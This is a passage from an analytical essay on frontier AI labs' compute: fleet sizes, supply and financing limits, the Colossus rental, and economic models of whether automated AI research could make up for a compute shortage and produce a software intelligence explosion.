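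A lab's compute usually grows faster than its spending, because chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The reverse can happen when chips are scarce. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to meet demand in the third quarter, at prices well above its long-term contracts.

### Compute outside the leading labs

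The five medians for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but buyers need time to install new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that if installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running, and the labs used about half. The article's best guess is that the five had less than half.

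The rest of the compute ran smaller labs' language models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics, among other things. A leading lab can't take it all over immediately, because cloud customers have committed to much of it in long contracts. The lab has to wait for those contracts to expire or pay the customers to give up their chips. By taking over this compute, the leading labs as a group can grow faster than the industry. But since they can all bid for it, one lab gains on the others only if it pays more or signs contracts sooner.

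### Compute inside a parent company

A parent company can reserve the chips it already owns for its own lab. At the end of 2025, Google was running 1.84 million H100e that DeepMind did not use, more than OpenAI's whole fleet. Meta had over 800,000 that its frontier lab did not use. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and rent nearly all their compute.

To give all of its chips to DeepMind, Google would have to cut off its cloud customers and shut down the systems behind its advertising. This would also take compute away from a rival, since Anthropic is one of those cloud customers, but it would be expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033.

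In a milder and more likely version, the cloud companies keep more of their new capacity for themselves. Anthropic warned investors about this in its prospectus because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing while developing competing models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the three have been unwilling to provide all the capacity Anthropic needs.

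### Compute that serves users

A lab could also stop serving customers and use the freed chips for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so using all of it for research would have roughly doubled its research compute, from about 870,000 to 1.74 million H100e.

A lab that did this would lose nearly all of the revenue that helps pay for its chips. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). That is more than its cloud bill for 2025. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

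Anthropic would gain less research compute by diverting it from customers, and would lose more revenue. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending, while at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Moving all the rest to research would increase research compute by at most half. The $2.4 billion of compute that served customers brought in $16.3 billion of revenue, so each dollar of compute taken from them would cost almost seven dollars of revenue. Anthropic would do better to keep its customers and rent more chips, if any were available. Some customers are also served on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own platforms, where a lab may not be able to reassign the chips.

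The table compares these options, using the end-of-2025 medians for every lab except Anthropic. The last column shows how much longer rivals would need to catch up if effective compute rose in proportion to the compute the lab gained. This assumption overstates the extra time in the two serving-compute cases, where only research gets more chips.

| Step | Before and after | Gain | Worth at 12-fold yearly growth |
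|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind takes all of Google's running AI chips | 1.58 to 3.42 million H100e | 2.2 times | 3.7 months |
| Meta's lab takes all of Meta's running AI chips | 1.00 to 1.81 million H100e | 1.8 times | 2.9 months |
| OpenAI moves all serving compute to research | 0.87 to 1.74 million H100e | 2 times | 3.3 months |
| Anthropic moves all other compute to research | 66% to 100% of compute spending | 1.5 times | 2.0 months |

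A lab can also move chips within its research budget from experiments to the final training run. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that labs could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if their total compute grew more slowly. This would make the next model stronger but leave fewer chips for the experiments that later models depend on.

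### How long the headroom lasts

The compute that the leading labs don't yet use gives them headroom, meaning room to grow faster than the world's supply. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* illustrates how quickly they could use it up. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

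share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles to 40% when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln (4/3), or about 2.4 years. Epoch AI rounds this to two and a half. It reaches 80% after another 2.4 years.

Supply has since grown more slowly than the example assumes. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in AI compute capacity at 2.6-fold over the year. The table repeats the calculation with that figure and adds a case for all five labs, starting from 38%. Their combined medians grew 4.2-fold in 2025, so fourfold growth is a fair assumption for the group.

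| Group growing 4x a year | World supply growing 3x | World supply growing 2.6x |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs, from 20% to 40% | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Two labs, from 20% to 80% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Five labs, from 38% to 80% | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

If the count starts at the end of 2025, the five labs would reach 80% of the world's AI compute between autumn 2027 and summer 2028. Their growth probably won't be this smooth, because the remaining users will bid more for chips as their supply shrinks, and the labs may not be able to keep paying for fourfold growth.

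Once the headroom is gone, the labs' combined compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, total investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

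Progress would slow but not stop, because even flat investment adds to the stock of chips for years. Leads would last somewhat longer. If hardware grows 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold and software still improves threefold, effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. A lab with twice its rival's compute would then be four months ahead instead of 3.3.

### What stops a lab from buying faster

Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a lab buying up to $1 billion of chips waits about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, a project of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three, and an investment large enough to require a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Epoch predicted that these delays would soon slow the growth of compute, which was then about 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI.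 So far growth has sped up instead, and OpenAI's spending now triples each year, but labs placed many of the orders behind that growth well in advance. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

Computing capacity can take months to come online after a lab signs a contract for it. In late 2025, Meta agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion over about six years. By early 2026, Meta was paying at most about a third of the contract's full yearly rate, because CoreWeave was still bringing the capacity online.

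Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining a processor to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging that requires special equipment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that memory and advanced packaging, rather than processors, had limited production in 2025. Memory made up 63% of component costs by the spring of 2026, up from 52% two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Switching processor factories from other products to AI chips would therefore probably not multiply the supply, because the extra processors would be useless without memory to go with them.

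A data centre also needs electricity, and land with a large grid connection is scarce. For one group of projects, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack used five sites from several developers, totalling 1.43 gigawatts, so that construction could proceed in parallel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, which removes one source of dispute but doesn't speed up construction of the lines.

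A lab can raise more money for compute than its revenue would suggest. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Anthropic announced a building programme when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders provided nearly $50 billion of debt for it. According to Epoch AI, a separate company borrows money to buy Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders asked for 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part. Google made similar promises for the buildings.

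But the big technology companies that build data centres also face financial limits. The combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It can cover the roughly $70 billion due within a year, but paying the rest depends on revenue and new investors. Finance will limit a lab with disappointing sales much more than it limited Anthropic.

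When all these limits apply at once, prices rise. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment.

### Colossus 1 and other quick gains

Anthropic found a large amount of compute within weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold. Users were complaining about outages and usage limits. Anthropic responded by renting all of Colossus 1 from Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026).

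The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is equal to 24% of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. The companies announced the deal on 6 May, and the capacity arrived over May and June. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it increases by 24% in about a month.

Getting compute quickly was expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about what it spent in an average two months of 2025. The price per chip is unclear because the size of the Colossus 2 share isn't public, but another deal gives a rough idea. From October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long-term contracts in 2025. Google's willingness to pay three times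 as much is good evidence that it had no idle chips of its own.

SpaceX could sell compute because it had built capacity faster than its lab needed it. The first part of Colossus 1 took 122 days to build. The two Colossus sites grew from about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to 1.4 million around the middle of 2026, faster than any other fleet in the table grew in 2025. Even after the rental to Anthropic, about 1.1 million H100e remained for SpaceXAI, well above what it had in December. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the lab was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. The Decoder infers that demand for Grok alone could not pay for Colossus 1.

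IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that later agreements raise what Anthropic pays SpaceX to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. However, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX cancelled, it could give the chips to its own lab, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them in a market where it normally orders a year or more ahead.

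Other quick additions came from orders placed earlier. Amazon expanded the Indiana campus it runs for Anthropic by around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second quarter to the third, reaching 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. When supply grows this fast, a lab that stops buying chips soon loses any lead it had in them.

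### The two premises now and after the headroom is gone

The premise about reserves holds fairly well at present. Any of the steps in the earlier table would give a lab a one-time gain of two to four months and would cost it or its parent company a great deal of income. Google has the largest reserve. DeepMind's research used very roughly 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so if Google had stopped everything else and put all 3.42 million into research, it would have gained a factor of 3.4, worth about six months. Google seems very unlikely to do this for commercial reasons, but it might if its leaders believed that a few months' lead would decide the contest.

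The premise that no lab can add compute much faster than its rivals is weaker. In 2025 the five labs' compute growth ranged from threefold to nearly sixfold, and a year later Anthropic's spending was still growing faster than OpenAI's. If their compute grew at the same rates as their spending, fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, Anthropic would gain about 1.4 months on OpenAI each year. So far faster growth has mostly helped labs that were behind. Anthropic had about half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and about two-thirds as much a year later. But nothing in the supply chain makes a lab slow down once it catches up. If Anthropic overtook OpenAI and kept growing faster, its lead would widen.

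Once the headroom is gone, a lab can outgrow the others only by taking chips they would otherwise have had. Suppose four labs share all of the world's AI compute equally and one of them raises its share from 25% to 40%. The others fall to 20% each, so it has twice as much as any of them. If it had taken the same number of chips from other users, the other labs would have stayed at 25% and its advantage would have been only 1.6 times. Long contracts, some of which run into the 2030s, slow these shifts. Labs that rent from a competitor are the most exposed, and Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, is best placed to favour its own lab.

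Hardware alone would still be unlikely to produce a runaway lead. Even if one of the four labs obtained 70% of all AI compute and left 10% to each of the others, its sevenfold advantage would be worth a little over 11 months at 7.8-fold yearly growth. The lab would then have little compute left to gain, so its lead could keep growing only if its software improved faster than its rivals' did, or if progress slowed for everyone.

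## Whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute

The argument's fourth premise is that better software cannot make up for the compute a leading lab lacks. The main threat to this premise is AI systems that do AI research. A lab could run thousands of them on hardware it already has, and if they improved its software fast enough, it could pull ahead without buying more chips. The extreme case is the software-only singularity described earlier, also called a software intelligence explosion. How far this could go depends on whether extra research work can replace experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

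### The ceiling on research speed

Economists have a standard formula for output that needs two inputs, each of which can partly replace the other. For AI research it reads

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute a lab uses for experiments, L is the research work that people and AI systems do, and Y is the pace of software progress. α sets the weight of compute relative to research work, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough research work can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck.

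Suppose that both inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5) and that K, L and Y all start at 1. With ρ = −0.4 and compute fixed, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.4))^(−2.5)

With ten times as much research work, L^(−0.4) is about 0.4, the sum in brackets is about 0.7, and progress is 2.4 times as fast. A hundred times as much research work makes it 3.9 times as fast. As L keeps growing, its term shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches 0.5, so no amount of research work can make progress more than 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times as fast. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ.

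| ρ | σ | 10x research work | 100x | 1,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |

In the rows from −0.4 to 0, ten times the research work speeds up progress by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2, so a lab that saw such a speed-up could hardly tell whether the speed-up had a ceiling of 5.7 times, a ceiling of 1,024 times or no ceiling.

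The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute. If one lab has 1.5 times as much experiment compute as another, and both have more automated researchers than they can use, then under the formula the first lab progresses 1.5 times as fast.

Automated researchers also use chips that the lab needs for experiments and customers. OpenAI has already shifted compute towards them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

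### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that researchers depend on experiments, so more ideas are of little use if nobody can test them. A lab can plan its experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, its progress slows because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more experiments.

Epoch AI put this in economic terms, in a passage that Forethought quotes. It said that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research and looked at other industries, where inputs are often complements. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that with such a value, a software-only acceleration would fade before software became even ten times as efficient.

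Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, could not tell where Epoch's last figure came from, but he agrees that a ρ of −0.4 would leave little room for an explosion. He had been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. If software normally improves threefold a year, that is ten and a half years of progress in one year, which a ceiling of 32 would allow but a ceiling of 5.7 would not. But if software normally improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the same increase is five years of progress, and even a ceiling of 5.7 would narrowly allow it.

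One lab could pull away with far less than that. With ρ = −0.4, ten times the research work would raise yearly software progress from threefold to roughly 15-fold, at least until ideas became harder to find. So a bottleneck strong enough to prevent an explosion might still let a lab with many automated researchers outpace a rival with few.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research, partly because they have to be extrapolated so far. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research work by many thousands. Nobody has tested the formula behind the estimates over such a range, and economists use it more because its mathematics is convenient than because evidence supports its exact shape.

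Another reason to distrust the formula at extremes is that it limits the gains from adding compute just as it limits the gains from adding researchers. With ρ = −0.4, a lab that kept the same researchers could never go more than 5.7 times faster, however many chips it bought. Yet labs' compute has grown far more than their research staff over the past decade, and they still want more of it. This objection works only if raw compute is the right input to count. Even then, it shows only that we can't locate the ceiling on research work from factory data, not that the ceiling is high.

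Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over the long run, ρ seems to be close to zero, and Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones. When one input becomes abundant, firms at first can't do much with it, but they eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. But they would have to test these new ways of working, and thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the months needed to train each new generation of AI as a separate obstacle from the limited number of experiments.

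Economic estimates measure what happens when a firm adds workers, but automated researchers would also get smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, already slightly above the ceiling of 5.7. A sceptic can reply that eight guesses are thin evidence. The formula also counts a smarter researcher as several ordinary ones, so the same ceiling applies. Smarter researchers get around the bottleneck only if they also get more out of each experiment. They probably do to some extent, since good researchers are better at choosing what to test and notice sooner when a test has failed.

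A more fundamental reply is that a lab needs compute only to run experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same compute. If better software increased experiments and research work by the same factor, the two inputs would grow together, and it would no longer matter how well research work could replace experiments.

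Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, such as those using 1% of a lab's compute. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these, because they make the largest runs more powerful too. Davidson replies that labs may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run each year fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down. This counts against a very strict bottleneck but doesn't rule out a looser one, because labs also hired many more researchers during that decade, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

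Davidson also questions whether every route to better AI needs many experiments. In the formula, the scarcest input limits progress. But a lab may need only one route to work, and he lists several: extrapolating from small experiments, designing much better ones, improving the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), or having models generate data that makes the next model better. A shortage of compute would stop an explosion only if it limited all of these routes.

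Cheap ways to make up for a shortage of compute may soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly, with each 1% gain in speed costing an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and newer models may do better.

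Finally, Davidson finds low ceilings hard to believe. He asks how much faster progress would be if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a lab today. They could run smaller experiments, end failing ones early, optimise every part of the lab's software and have much better ideas. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Most of his case depends on this judgement, which he based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not measurements. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

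He concludes that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion early on but might well do so later. He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He says that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference until research work has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table suggests that it matters earlier. With 1,000 times the research work, progress at ρ = −0.2 is only a third as fast as at ρ = 0.

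### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory data with evidence from AI labs. They used spending on researchers and compute by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each lab chooses the mix of researchers and compute that produces the research it wants at the lowest cost. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the lab uses more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds.

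Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2.6, labs use six times as much compute per researcher, so spending on compute triples relative to spending on pay. If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and spending on compute falls by about 30% relative to spending on pay. Economists can therefore estimate σ by comparing changes in relative prices with changes in how much compute labs use per researcher.

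Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database, pay from financial statements and job adverts, and the price of compute from rental rates. They had no direct figures for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every lab in every year.

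The first calculation used total research compute and gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute had become much cheaper relative to pay, and labs had shifted their budgets towards it, as they would if compute and research work were good substitutes.

The second calculation replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

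where x is larger if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. This calculation gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra research work adds nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

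The result reverses because the first calculation uses the price of a unit of compute, while the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. If the price of compute halves while the largest training runs grow eightfold, a near-frontier experiment costs four times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first calculation, that share grew as compute got cheaper, which is typical of substitutes. In the second, it grew as experiments got more expensive, which would happen only if researchers could not easily replace compute.

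The choice between the two calculations affects how plausible an explosion looks. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, an explosion requires software research to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI. They find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion at least looks possible.

The first calculation uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. The second calculation depends more on the assumed one-to-three ratio of research compute to training compute. If that ratio never changes, every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The ratio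 may not be right for 2024 either. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and experiments used the other 90%.

The first result also depends on the years included and on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020 on, σ fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values below 1. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and a ceiling of over 300, inside the range Davidson prefers.

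The second result can hardly be literally true. If extra research work added nothing without more large experiments, labs would have little reason to compete for top researchers. The two estimates mainly show how much depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can keep running more experiments as their software becomes more efficient. But better software won't let a lab with fixed compute run more tests if it has to test ideas near full size.

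### Returns to research effort

Even if research work could fully replace compute, an explosion might not follow, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers describe this with a second number, the returns to research effort (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why the threshold for r is 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort then equals compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling the efficiency doubles the research workforce. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling, and slows down if r is below 1.

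For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If r is 2, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. If r is 0.5, the second takes 24 months and the third takes 48. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

This threshold applies if research work is the only input a lab needs. Suppose instead that research work and experiment compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, and that experiment compute stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles only the research work, which raises the combined research effort by a factor of about 1.4. By Whitfill and Wu's condition for this case, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. If more efficient software also proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues, the threshold returns to 1.

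Economists estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones. The table shows four of them.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
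| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the compute needed to run models, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central values for modern AI all lie between 1 and 2. They would be high enough for an explosion if a lab needed only research work, but too low if it also needed a lot of compute for experiments and better software could not reduce that need. Forethought's report on automating AI research is more favourable to an explosion, concluding that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

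The estimates for computer vision and language models come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill consider the data behind such figures weak. For instance, some estimates measure research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas that came from other fields. A study that undercounts the growth in research effort overstates the returns.

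### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the returns to research by how much a better model adds to a lab's research effort and by how much better algorithms improve the model. The product is the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI research. If it is above 1, progress can accelerate without more compute or more human researchers.

They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They take the returns to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. Raising algorithmic efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each additional point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

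Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much a point has added so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of this came from those 16 points, each point was worth

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a lab's progress also depends on inputs other than its engineers' work. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

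Their conclusion depends on how fast software improves. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. These data aren't enough to tell whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

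Even if it crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others, especially the parts where it can quickly check whether a change worked. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, training would still use half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. A growth spurt could still matter in a race between labs, because a lab that had one a few months before its rivals would be ahead while the spurt lasted.

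### Tadepalli's two conditions

Models of this feedback usually treat many copies of a weak AI as equivalent to one strong AI. Tadepalli, an economist at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, thinks this is wrong for research, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding AI researcher. His model therefore separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output a lab gets from each unit of compute on the tasks that AI can do.

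Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Under the Tadepalli model's main assumptions, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute to run it. If it could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same number of automated researchers over more tasks, and there are too few of them to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

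Tadepalli estimates AI capability from METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. He calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. By this measure, capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. The 60% figure depends on how research work is divided between short and long tasks, which he estimates from just 15 test tasks that take people longer than four hours.

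Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, it has been growing by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, which gives returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. In the earlier example, each doubling would then take only about 4% less time than the one before.

Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, accounting for 45% of it, was how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

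However, this model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about. Tadepalli notes that if experiment compute counted as a research input, research effort would have grown at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The returns would then be 0.92/1.15 = 0.8, below the threshold. And if better software didn't reduce the compute that experiments need, a lab with fixed experiment compute would need returns well above 1.

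Other omissions could make the model underestimate how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. The model assumes that some tasks always require people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task. Such an AI might waste far fewer experiments, which would partly make up for the missing compute.

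### Innovations that work best at large scale

Most of these calculations leave out the scale-dependent innovations that MIT FutureTech identified, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The group estimated that training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and according to Tadepalli, these innovations account for a factor of 2,700 of that gain. The rest is a factor of only about 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year.

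If this second kind of progress were the only kind that could continue without more compute, the returns to research would be about 0.1, too low for a software intelligence explosion. That estimate is too pessimistic for a lab that already trains very large models, because when it discovers a new scale-dependent method, it gets the full benefit the method offers at its present scale. With fixed compute, it misses only the further gains the method would bring in even larger runs. Some of the software progress that researchers measured in the past consisted of those further gains, as growing training runs got more out of methods that labs already knew.

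Scale-dependent methods favour labs with more compute, even if every lab knows about them. In MIT FutureTech's tests, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the transformer's advantage over the older design by about 2.6. If a new method behaved like this and two labs adopted it at the same time, a lab with ten times its rival's compute would see its tenfold advantage in effective compute become about 26-fold. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, that lab's lead would increase from 11 months to almost 16.

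The effect is much smaller between labs with closer amounts of compute. If a lab had 1.5 times its rival's compute, its advantage would grow to about 1.8 times, which would lengthen its lead from 2 months to 2.8. The tests also used tiny training runs, and the advantage of a method can't keep growing at this rate forever. But the effects of several such methods in a row would add up.

The lab with more compute is also more likely to find these methods, since small tests may not reveal their value. Automated researchers would not remove the other lab's disadvantage unless they could predict from small tests how a method would perform at full scale.

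Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI tasked with improving itself on fixed compute might discover algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic researchers with few chips already do to some extent. A leading lab could then keep improving its AI without more hardware. But poorer labs could also copy these methods more easily, because they would not need a huge training run to benefit from them.

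## How close the leading labs are

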